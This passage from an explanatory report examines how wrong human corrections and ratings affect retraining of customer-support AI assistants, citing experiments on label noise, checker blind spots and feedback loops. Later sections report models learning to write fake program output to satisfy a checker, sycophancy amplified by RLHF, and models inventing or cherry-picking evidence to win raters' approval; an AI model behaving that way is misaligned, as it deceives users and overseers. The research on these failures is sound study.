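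Accepted drafts cause the same problem, because people miss some kinds of error far more often than others, as they did in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. If a company assumes that people miss errors at the same rate in all drafts, it will trust acceptances too much when a wrong answer is fluent and plausible, because people are most likely to accept those answers. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) notes that adjusting for this properly requires the rate for each item. A company can't measure those rates directly.

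Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested what happens when flips follow the content. They made the flips depend on features of the two answers, such as their length, and trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on a public preference collection called UltraFeedback. They then measured how often it ranked clean pairs correctly:

| Pairs flipped | Ordinary DPO | Correction with one fixed rate | Separate rate for each pair |
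|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The fixed-rate correction helped a little at 20% but did worse than chance at 40%. The last column shows the paper's own method, which alternates between training the assistant and training a small extra model to predict each pair's flip rate.

The methods differ most on records to which the current assistant assigns a low probability. Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the assistant gives the recorded order a 5% chance. Ordinary DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.95, and the fixed-rate correction gives it 1.28. The method of Xu and colleagues gives it 0.12, because such an unlikely record is probably a mistake. Under their method, the weight is zero if the estimated flip rate is 50%, and above that the assistant is trained towards the reverse order.

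This protects the assistant from flipped pairs, but a badly needed correction also looks surprising. When the refund period changes from ten days to five, an assistant confident about ten days will assign a low probability to every correct edit. The experiment didn't test such a change, since its test pairs came from the same unchanging data. It also favored the new method, because it used the same general kind of formula to choose which pairs to flip. Real operators' mistakes may not depend on answer length or any other feature a developer thinks to include.

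### Adding a little clean feedback

Developers can't always identify wrong corrections from the feedback alone. If operators nearly always reject long answers, developers can't tell from the records whether long answers are usually bad or operators are wrong about them. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) settles such questions with a small set of answers whose labels are known to be right. It trains a reward model on single ratings, such as a thumbs-up, instead of pairs of answers, which suits live feedback because users rarely compare answers.

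CleanRM uses a separate overcorrection rate s and blind-spot rate 1 − r for each answer. The corrected loss for an accepted answer is

[r × loss if right − s × loss if wrong] / (r − s),

and a similar formula covers flagged answers. On average these again give the loss from clean labels. At the example desk, r − s is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

The difficult step is finding r and s for each answer. CleanRM does this as follows:

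1. A small neural network reads the request and the answer and guesses the two rates.
2. The method uses the guesses to undo the expected errors, which turns each recorded rating into an estimate of the true one.
3. It matches these estimates with the clean ratings of similar answers. The matching technique, optimal transport, finds the cheapest way to turn one set of points into another. Here the cost depends on how much the ratings differ and how dissimilar the texts are.
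4. It adjusts the network to lower that cost, and then trains the reward model with the resulting rates.

Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is right on average if the estimated rates are right and r is greater than s for every answer, meaning that people are more likely to flag the answer when it is wrong than when it is right. The second condition can fail. Most participants in the emissions experiment rejected the correct BlackBerry figure, so they would have had to reject a wrong one even more often to meet it. The proof that the method can find the rates also requires clean examples of both right and wrong answers close to each noisy one, and a rare refund rule might not have any.

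They tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, three public collections of rated answers. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied from answer to answer. The results below are R² scores on clean test data, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
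|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss with one rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best rival without clean feedback | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best rival with clean feedback | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement came from estimating a rate for each answer. CleanRM's advantage over the best rivals is small, and several of them had lower average absolute error. The best rival without clean feedback did about as well as the best one with it, so clean labels aren't enough unless the method uses them well. The comparison lacks a reward model trained on the clean 5% alone, which would have shown how much the noisy 95% contributed.

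The better reward models produced safer assistants. Pan and colleagues used them to train two models of 8 billion parameters, then tried to get harmful answers with prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. An AI model judged 66.5% of Qwen3-8B's responses safe after training with the uncorrected reward model, 74.9% with the best competing reward model and 79.4% with CleanRM.

At the example desk, 5% would mean checking 50 drafts a day, which would take an expert about four hours at five minutes each. The company may need fewer, since R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels flipped and only a fifth of the clean set. But a reward model set each label's chance of being flipped in these experiments, so the errors were predictable from the text. CleanRM would probably do worse on errors that depend on who the operator was, how tired they were or whether they had read the new policy,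 unless the company added that information.

### Doubting a single correction

All of these methods estimate how often a type of correction is wrong. Researchers in robotics have instead tried to judge each correction by whether it makes sense to the system that receives it.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee while a person pushes the arm to change how it moves. The robot represents the person's goal as weights on features it can measure, such as the cup's distance from the table, and adjusts those weights to fit each push. If the person is tilting the cup upright, but the robot has no feature for tilt and the push also moves the cup slightly nearer the table, the robot adjusts its weights as if the person wanted the cup lower.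 The researchers call this unintended learning.

Their method estimates whether any goal the robot can represent explains the push. It measures how the push changed the known features, then calculates the gentlest push that would have had the same effect. Someone who wants the cup lower will press straight down, so the actual push will be close to the gentlest one. If the actual push was much harder or mostly sideways, the person probably wanted something the robot can't represent. The resulting score, situational confidence, serves the same purpose as the reliability β, but for one push instead of one person.

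The robot uses this score, together with examples of pushes whose purpose was known, to estimate the probability p that one of its features explains the new push. It then updates each weight roughly as follows:

new weight = old weight − step size × p × change in the feature.

When p is near 1, the robot learns as usual. When p is near 0, it hardly learns anything.

Twelve people tried both this method and an ordinary one that always learns from a push. The robot had the feature that people needed to correct in two of the four tasks and lacked it in the other two. When the feature was missing, the new method kept the robot's path significantly closer to the ideal one, and its weights shifted less. When the robot had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants' survey answers about unintended learning differed significantly between the methods, but their answers about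 whether the robot completed the task or understood them did not. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push its features can't account for still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler rule, also on 12 people. After each push, the robot updated only the feature that changed most. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction than when it updated everything at once, and participants reported less need to undo corrections. When both the cup's angle and its height needed fixing, the robot's final weights were closer to the intended ones. When only the height needed fixing, the angle stayed closer to correct, but the robot learned the height less accurately.

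To apply the same rule to text, so that the assistant learns from just one of an operator's changes, a developer would have to decide which changes count as large, for example by separating facts from style. If an operator changes one word in the refund period and also rewrites the greeting, the greeting is the larger change to the text, but the refund period is the important one.

Situational confidence is also harder to use with a language model. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with more ways to describe goals will more easily find one that fits, even if it's wrong. Even their simple robot did this. When people guided its arm away from their bodies, some of the paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was the reason. A language model can generate a plausible reason for almost any edit, so it would seldom find an edit that no reason fits.

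A correction can make sense and still be false. If an operator changes a correct refund period of "five days" to "ten", the operator's intent is clear, so situational confidence would be high, but the customer would get the wrong information. The method therefore suits ambiguous reactions better than factual mistakes. For ambiguous reactions, a developer could get a similar effect from an AI judge that abstains when unsure.

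### Weight it, drop it or store it elsewhere

A company that has reason to doubt a correction can make it count less in training, discard it, or store it outside the model's weights, where someone can remove it later.

Weighting wastes the least information, but the gain over discarding may be small. Suppose two operators each supply 1,000 corrections, one with a flip rate of 5% and the other with a flip rate of 40%. By the rule above, the first operator's corrections are worth 1,000 × 0.9² = 810 clean ones, and the second's are worth 1,000 × 0.2² = 40.

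| Policy | Equivalent clean corrections |
|---|---|
| Use all 2,000 equally | 605 |
| Discard the careless operator's | 810 |
| Weight each operator by 1 − 2ε | 850 |

Using all corrections equally is clearly the worst choice. Weighting beats discarding by only 5%, and errors in the estimated flip rates could easily erase that advantage. For very unreliable correctors, discarding is simpler and nearly as good. The case for weighting is much stronger with moderately reliable people. If the second operator's flip rate were 20%, weighting would be worth 1,170 clean corrections, compared with 810 for discarding.

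The calculation treats all corrections as interchangeable. If the careless operator is the only one who handles tax invoices, discarding that operator's corrections leaves the assistant with no feedback on them. Pan and colleagues note that filters that discard individual suspicious-looking corrections can remove correct feedback on difficult cases. Such filters would also remove the first corrections after a policy change. Weighting corrections instead of discarding them reduces this problem, since a small but steady number of surprising corrections can still add up, but it doesn't solve it.

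Both policies are hard to reverse. Once a wrong correction has influenced the weights, the company has to go back to an earlier version of the model and retrain without it, or add new examples that teach the opposite. A rule stored in an external memory is easier to find and remove.

*Learning on the Job* measured how much agents could learn this way over four attempts at each of 97 simulated bank-support tasks. The agents could search about 700 policy documents, and after every conversation they could write a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that" for later attempts. Some agents found out only whether they had succeeded, while others also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

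| Model | No memory | Told only success or failure | Also given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

These success rates are averages over the four attempts, including the first, when the memory was nearly empty, so they understate the improvement. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the last. Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without memory. But it was less consistent with corrections than with simple verdicts. After solving a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt 65% of the time with corrections and 88% of the time with verdicts.

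The memory also helped a different model. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, far more often than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's rules. A company could therefore keep its memory when it replaces the model, although any false rules would probably carry over too.

Every verdict and correction in the study was right, so it doesn't measure what false rules would do. The researchers, who work for the company that makes the memory system, say that unreliable feedback was out of scope. Each agent also worked through the same 97 tasks repeatedly, so the results are relevant to a support desk with recurring problems but provide little evidence about new ones.

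Some features of the system might make a mistake harder to correct. The agents had instructions never to contradict or weaken a rule marked as verified, and to save a separate note if their experience conflicted with it. This is sensible when all corrections are right, but if an operator supplied the wrong refund period, the false rule would stay in force and the evidence against it would only be recorded in a note. The system also merges similar rules and derives new ones from groups of old ones, so deleting the original rule might leave the error in others. To be able to remove a correction completely, the company has to record which rules came from it.

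Memory has another disadvantage. In training, good edits on related requests can outweigh a mistaken one, but a false rule in memory can determine the answer the next time a similar customer writes. If the example desk turned every correction into a rule, it would add 40 harmful rules on its first day.

The policies work better in sequence. The desk could store a doubtful correction as a provisional rule, which operators would see with the draft but the assistant would not rely on. Once an expert or a later outcome had settled which corrections were right, the desk could train on those at full weight and delete the rest. Training would lag behind the feedback, so a desk that needs a new refund rule to take effect the same day would have to send that correction to an expert first.

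## What happens to small errors over many rounds of retraining?

A company can measure how often its operators' corrections are wrong and adjust training to account for this, but the measurement soon goes out of date. Each retrained assistant makes different mistakes, and usually fewer, so the same operators produce a different mix of good and harmful corrections.

### Better drafts, worse corrections

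Suppose that retraining works at the example support desk, and the share of wrong drafts (q) falls from 20% to 5%. The operators still fix 70% of wrong drafts (r) and spoil 5% of right ones (s). Out of 1,000 drafts a day, 50 are now wrong, and the operators fix 35 of them. They also spoil an average of 47.5 of the 950 right drafts. So 58% of their corrections (47.5 of 82.5) are now harmful, compared with 22% on the first day.

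| Error rate (q) | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts spoiled | Harmful share of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 40 | 22% |
| 10% | 70 | 45 | 39% |
| 6.7% | 46.7 | 46.7 | 50% |
| 5% | 35 | 47.5 | 58% |
| 2% | 14 | 49 | 78% |

If each correction moves the model equally, improvement stops when good and harmful corrections are equally common. That happens when qr = (1 − q)s, which gives

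q = s / (r + s) = 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 6.7%.

An assistant that started with an error rate below 6.7% would get worse until it reached that rate. Imitation leads to the same limit. If each new version exactly copied all of the operators' final answers, the error rate would fall from 20% to 10%, then to 7.5%, 6.9% and 6.7%.

When q is below the limit, the operators' checks increase the number of wrong answers customers receive. At q = 5%, customers receive 62.5 wrong answers a day with the checks, but would receive 50 if the desk sent every draft unchecked.

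The limit depends much more on overcorrection than on missed errors. Raising the catch rate from 70% to 90% lowers the limit only to 5.3%, while cutting the overcorrection rate from 5% to 1% lowers it to 1.4%. Once an assistant is fairly good, a desk may gain more from discouraging needless changes than from asking operators to look harder for errors.

This toy model depends on three doubtful assumptions: every correction has the same effect, the operators' errors are random, and r and s stay fixed as the drafts improve.

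### How far the limit depends on the assumptions

A different training method can remove the limit. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each request and a checker approves or rejects each one. Training then favors answers that scored above the average for that request. The desk's operators approve 95% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones, so a right draft scores better on average, however rare wrong drafts become. In this analysis, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero whenever the checker approves right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The checker's errors only slow the decline, though it becomes very slow near the end.

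The results differ because the toy model learns only from drafts that operators changed. At q = 5%, that excludes 902.5 right drafts a day that operators left alone. A desk that trains only on edits is closer to the toy model, while one that rewards accepted drafts and penalizes rejected ones is closer to the analysis by Rad and colleagues. But a real desk usually has one draft per request and one person's verdict on it, so it can't compare answers to the same request as directly as that analysis does.

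Experiments on code also suggest that models tolerate many random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on deliberately corrupted verdicts and reports its best average test score. The score was 0.892 with 5% wrong approvals and 5% wrong rejections, and 0.869 with 30% of each. It was still 0.781 with 50% of each, when the verdicts contain no information, so much of the score probably did not come from the feedback. Most of these figures are also the peak of a single run, so they don't show any later decline.

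Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic, using a checker designed to make particular kinds of error. Random errors and systematic rejections of right answers only delayed learning, but systematic approvals of wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker approved any answer close to the right number, accuracy stopped improving too early. When it approved any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write fake program output. The share of wrong approvals at the start did not predict which outcome would follow, so a desk's average catch rate may be a poor guide to the harm its missed errors will do.

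The last assumption, that r and s stay fixed, conflicts with research on how people search for rare things. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. But people also raised fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare.

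At the support desk, the catch rate r would therefore probably fall as the drafts improved, but so would the overcorrection rate s, and the limit depends only on their ratio. Suppose r had fallen to 50% and s to 2% by the time q reached 5%. The operators would fix 25 drafts and spoil 19, so the assistant would still be improving, and the limit would be 3.8% instead of 6.7%.

A desk that planted many wrong drafts as tests might catch more errors but also spoil more right answers, which could raise the harmful share of its corrections. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues used cancerous cells for half of the gold questions (those with known answers), although only 20% of the other cells were cancerous. People then missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Asking people for probabilities worked better. After the researchers recalibrated these against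 the gold questions and averaged nine people's judgments, the labels missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. However, nine judgments per draft would be far too many for live feedback.

Some of the fall in r may be a sensible choice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who knows the AI's error rate and keeps checking as long as the expected benefit is worth the time. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes. This worker lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, whatever the AI's error rate, until the AI is good enough that the worker stops checking. In the desk's terms, r would fall from 96% at q = 20% to 83% at q = 5%. A better assistant would save time but not improve the answers. Lijo tested parts of the model only on AI reviewers, which checked either nearly everything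 or very little instead of adjusting smoothly.

### Errors that the checker never sees

Missed errors can also limit improvement, because nobody supplies the right answer. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) study this in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. They use a cascade, a system in which a cheap model answers every question and another model checks the answers. When the checker rejects an answer, a stronger model writes a replacement, which goes to the user and is used to train the cheap model. Accepted answers go to the user but are not used for training.

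The checker catches errors in a share qr of the answers and misses errors in a share q(1 − r). Training removes the kinds of error that the checker catches and keeps the rest. If q₀ and r₀ are the rates at the start, the share of wrong answers reaching users therefore cannot fall below

q₀ × (1 − r₀).

At the support desk, this floor is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, which corresponds to the 60 errors that operators missed on the first day. It is close to the toy model's 6.7% only by coincidence. If operators never made a correct draft wrong, the toy model's limit would be zero, but this floor would still be 6%.

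The argument requires the checker to keep missing the same kinds of error. Operators who misremember a refund rule will do that, but operators who skim will miss a kind of error in one draft and fix it in another, so the assistant will still be trained against it. The argument also assumes that learning from caught errors doesn't reduce missed ones, which is rarely quite true. At the desk, operators catch errors in 14% of drafts and miss them in 6%. If training removed three missed errors for every seven caught ones, the floor would disappear.

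Rajput and colleagues tested the floor only on an artificial classification task, with a checker that accepted every answer in one region. The model started with an error rate of 43.8% and the checker missed 76.4% of the errors, so the formula gives a floor of 33.4%. After repeated training, users received wrong answers 24.9% of the time, which is below the floor because learning from caught errors had also reduced the missed ones. The rate was higher, at 29.6%, when the model also trained on accepted answers as if they were right, which is a reason for caution about rewarding every draft that an operator leaves unchanged.

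In an experiment with real language models, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered school mathematics problems while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini checked its answers. Training on the replacement answers made the model worse, whichever stronger model wrote them, so the experiment couldn't show whether the floor exists in practice. Over the rounds, between 14% and 32% of the answers reaching users were actually wrong, compared with about 13% for a copy without this training. But the dashboard, which used the checker to estimate the share of wrong answers, showed about 3% throughout.

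The checker also missed more errors when the model it was checking was stronger. It missed 12% of the errors made by a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those made by one with 14 billion, with no clear change among the three largest models. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are more convincing. If the same thing happened at the support desk, and the error rate halved from 20% to 10% while the blind-spot rate doubled from 30% to 60%, there would still be 60 missed errors a day.

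A better checker misses fewer errors, but it can also reject right answers. On harder problems, GPT-4o-mini missed 42% of the errors and GPT-4.1 only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, so it also rejected about 15% of the right ones. In a cascade, these rejections mostly waste money, since the stronger model's replacement is usually right too. An operator who rewrites that many right answers, however, may introduce errors.

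### What carries over to people

The checkers in the cascade study were AI models and its training results come from single runs, so its percentages are weak evidence about people. The problem with the dashboard still applies to human operators, because a measure based on their corrections can't count errors they don't notice. Between the first day and the day q reaches 5%, the share of drafts that operators change falls from 18% to 8.25%. A manager would see the same fall if the drafts never improved and the operators' catch rate dropped from 70% to 21%.

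People also seem to miss a larger share of an AI's errors as it improves, although the evidence is weaker. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked about 200 people to look for a letter T among similar shapes. A mock AI drew a box around the supposed T. Sometimes there was no T and the box surrounded another shape, an error that was easy to check. People noticed nearly all of these errors when the AI was right half the time, but a significantly smaller share when it was right 95% of the time. However, each person in the 95% group saw only two such errors, and a similar trend in a larger follow-up could have been due to chance.

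The errors in this experiment were equally obvious no matter how accurate the AI was, so people must have checked less carefully. In the cascade study, the errors themselves became harder to spot. A support desk with an improving assistant could have both problems at once.

A company also cannot rely on people to notice when an assistant gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, classify heart sounds with help from an AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0% over 40 cases, and the physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% reported the decline without prompting, and 37.5% did so when asked about changes in the system.

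Half of the physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly, so the physicians still had the skill but often deferred to the AI. At the start, when the AI was right 90% of the time, physicians using it were right less often than the AI alone. This matches the toy model's prediction that, with a good assistant, people spoil more right answers than they fix wrong ones.

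### Learning every night from customers' reactions

Few experiments last long enough to show the effects of many rounds of training. Kongsilp followed 127 runs of a small assistant that retrained every night, in some cases for a year. Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day the assistant tried to buy 30 products described by a simulated customer, who reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Overnight, the assistant trained a small set of added weights on these lessons and other recent ones. An exam on 50 other shopping requests, scored from 0 to 100, measured its progress. The assistant's starting score was about 13.

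The main difference between runs was the judge. In the first experiment, customers reacted plainly, and the average scores after 14 days were:

| Judge | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The customer's stated verdict, always interpreted correctly | 42 |
| The assistant's own opinion | 27 |
| The assistant's own opinion after seeing the customer's words | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

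At first, the assistant learned almost as fast from its own opinion as from the true outcome, reaching 55 by day 7, but then it lost most of the gain. In five year-long runs, an assistant that judged itself after seeing the customer's words peaked at 52 in the first week and ended the year at 5. A run that used the true outcome ended at 61. Kongsilp also tried four arrangements of the added weights, some designed to protect earlier learning, and scores declined with all four.

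The assistant learned a very simple skill, which was to complete a purchase. It did so in only 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after 14 days with the true outcome as feedback, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the assistant had mostly stopped buying anything. A support assistant has to learn many separate facts, so it might gain or lose its skill more slowly.

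### When politeness looks like success

As an alternative to self-judgment, Kongsilp used a separate model that classified the customer's reaction without seeing what the assistant had done. This classifier never changed during a run, so the assistant's training could not influence it. An early version worked reasonably well with plain customers, and four of its five runs reached 34 or more.

The next experiment used customers who behaved more like people. When the assistant bought nothing, the customer gave up politely about half the time. One customer asked for men's loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left. A new version of the classifier gave this reaction the highest possible score, with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a training example.

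Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night, when each was trained on one to three polite give-ups. The assistant hardly ever succeeded after that, so nearly every later lesson was also a failure, and these runs never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57 after 14 days. The experiment had no release gate, but one based on the morning exam would have blocked the first bad update.

Kongsilp then built a stricter classifier that first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result and, only if it was, whether the verdict was good. Silence, sarcasm, thanks for the effort, and moving on to another request did not count as clear verdicts, though Vigil's designers did count moving on as one. On recorded reactions, the stricter classifier mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier classifier. It also recognized fewer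 plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

Four of the five runs with the stricter classifier scored between 53 and 60 after 14 days, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. These results probably overstate how well the classifier works. Kongsilp built it after seeing the earlier failure, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers customer's reply. The simulated customers who tested it were also the ones who had exposed the problem. Using a larger model won't necessarily solve the problem, because the larger model that labelled the training examples mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions for approval.

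### When customers cannot see the outcome

The shoppers in these experiments always knew whether a purchase was right. The final experiment used airline and retail tasks from the customer-service test τ²-bench, and its simulated customers could not see the company's database. Their thanks were sincere, but 80% of the lessons were failures.

Kongsilp ran this experiment for 30 days with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. When the larger model learned from customers' reactions, its success rate fell from 23% to 4% over all exam tasks and from 25% to 2% on airline tasks. When it learned from the true outcome, its success rate on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%. The smaller model's success rate held steady on airline and retail tasks. Kongsilp suggests that this was because it learned little, but it received nearly as many lessons as the larger one (2.4 a day compared with 2.6), so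 the difference remains unexplained.

The 80% figure may be too high for a real company, because real customers might thank an assistant less often when it has failed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on an earlier version of the same test. The simulated customers were more cooperative, objected less to errors and rated the service more favorably. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found simulated customers more polite than people. But real customers can't see the database either, and in the first study, people's ratings had little to do with whether the final database was correct.

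Operators can usually check a draft against the booking system, so their approval is better evidence than a customer's thanks, provided they look. A company could record whether the operator opened the relevant booking or order before accepting a draft, and train only on acceptances where they did.

### Wrong, scarce and lopsided lessons

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score, where −1 would mean that runs with a higher share of failures always ended lower. This is only partial evidence that wrong lessons cause the decline, because an assistant that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. The correlation also comes largely from differences between judges. It weakens to −0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome, and among self-judging runs the share of failures predicted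 the score only weakly. The self-judging runs also let the assistant retry failed tasks and train on the comparison, which the true-outcome runs did not, so wrong lessons may not explain the whole gap in scores between the two groups.

The first night gives better evidence, because the assistant had not had time to collapse. Seven of the 20 runs with a reaction classifier learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or above. But these runs had at most six lessons on the first night, so one failure could make up most of the training. At a desk with 180 corrections a day, misreading a single polite customer would matter less, unless the same misreading affected a large share of the feedback.

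A shortage of lessons may explain why the stricter classifier worked for only two weeks. Its four surviving runs fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. They received about two lessons a day, while runs using the true outcome received about 20 and stayed near 62. Kongsilp doubts that the shortage alone is responsible, because runs with the early classifier kept their gains with even fewer lessons. But those runs lasted only 14 days, and the stricter classifier's runs had not declined by then either.

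One possible cause is repetition. Each night's training included roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 lessons a day, each lesson stayed in training for about two nights, but at two a day it stayed for about three weeks. The assistant may have overfitted to a few old examples. To test the effect of scarcity directly, Kongsilp proposes using the true outcome as the judge but allowing only two lessons a day. Accepting less certain reactions would supply more lessons but bring back some of the polite failures.

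Lessons can also be correct and plentiful but unevenly spread across tasks. In the customer-service experiment, about three-quarters of the lessons chosen by the true outcome came from airline tasks, because the models succeeded at those more often. The larger model improved on airline tasks, but its score fell from 11% to 6% on retail and from 32% to 10% on telecom, which it never practiced. The retail drop could be chance, since each condition had only three runs and the exams were short. The telecom drop is less likely to be chance, because telecom scores fell in all six runs that used the true outcome.

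A support desk could develop the same imbalance even if nobody makes a mistake. If the assistant already handles password resets well, operators will accept most of those drafts, and the accepted drafts used for training will be mostly password resets. Capping each topic's share of the training data would address this directly, though Kongsilp did not test a cap. But the assistant would then train repeatedly on the few good examples from difficult topics, and that kind of repetition may have harmed the runs with scarce lessons.

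## What happens when the assistant learns which mistakes its correctors make?

An error that operators miss can persist because nobody corrects it. Training on ratings or acceptances can also make such an error more common, because a wrong answer that correctors like earns at least as much reward as a good one.

Suppose an assistant writes ten candidate answers to one request and correctors rate each out of 10. They give the nine good answers a 7 and the tenth, which is wrong but sounds authoritative, a 9. If the assistant picked an answer at random, it would send the customer the wrong one 10% of the time. If it picks the highest-rated answer, it sends the wrong one every time, even though the correctors misjudged only one answer in ten.

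### Choosing from more candidates

Mild selection usually helps, because correctors do recognize most bad answers. Suppose that 90% of an assistant's answers are good and get a 7, 9% are bad and get a 3, and 1% are bad but get a 10. The assistant writes N answers and sends the one with the highest rating, a method called best-of-N. The customer gets a bad answer if any of the N is overrated or if all of them are plainly bad:

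share of bad answers = 1 − 0.99ᴺ + 0.09ᴺ.

| Candidates (N) | Bad answers sent | Share of those that correctors recognize as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 29% |
| 10 | 9.6% | Almost none |
| 100 | 63% | Almost none |

Choosing from two candidate answers removes most of the bad ones, but choosing from 100 makes the assistant six times worse than no selection at all, even though bad answers have a much lower average rating (3.7) than good ones. A company that measured its correctors on single answers would report a catch rate of 90%, when the actual rate for the answers it sends is close to zero with ten candidates.

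Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training against a reward has much the same effect. In the idealized form of reinforcement learning they analyze, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × rating), where k measures how hard training pushes towards high ratings, and then rescales the results to add up to one. With the ratings above, the share of bad answers falls from 10% to 6% when k is 0.5, but rises to 18% when k is 1 and 82% when k is 2. Bad answers become more common exactly when the average of e^(k × rating) is higher for them than for good answers. When k is small, this depends on which group has the higher average rating, but when k is large, a few overrated bad answers can make bad answers more common even if their average rating is lower.

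Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, so stronger optimization amplifies whichever behaviour the reward favours.

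They suspect, but did not test, that assistants lean most strongly towards agreement when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, ratings from ordinary users are riskier than those from support agents, who judge replies to other people's questions.

### Do people approve more errors after training?

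*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a long story. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program. The researchers knew which answers were right.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after training |
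|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the reward model built for the task, people approved 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained model had started to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories. In the programming task, it wrote faulty code that was harder to read and still passed the simple tests people tried.

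These numbers are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut off the stories so early that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not see the stories, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When they fixed these problems in the setting with the general reward model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they also switched to a newer model, reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people.

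The original researchers reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they hid the story deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long document either. That makes the experiment poor evidence about ordinary training, where developers try to give the reward model the information it needs. It is more relevant to live feedback from customers who can't see whether their booking went through. The programming result may be more reliable than the others. The cuts affected only about a third of the programming prompts, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect.

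### The GPT-4o update

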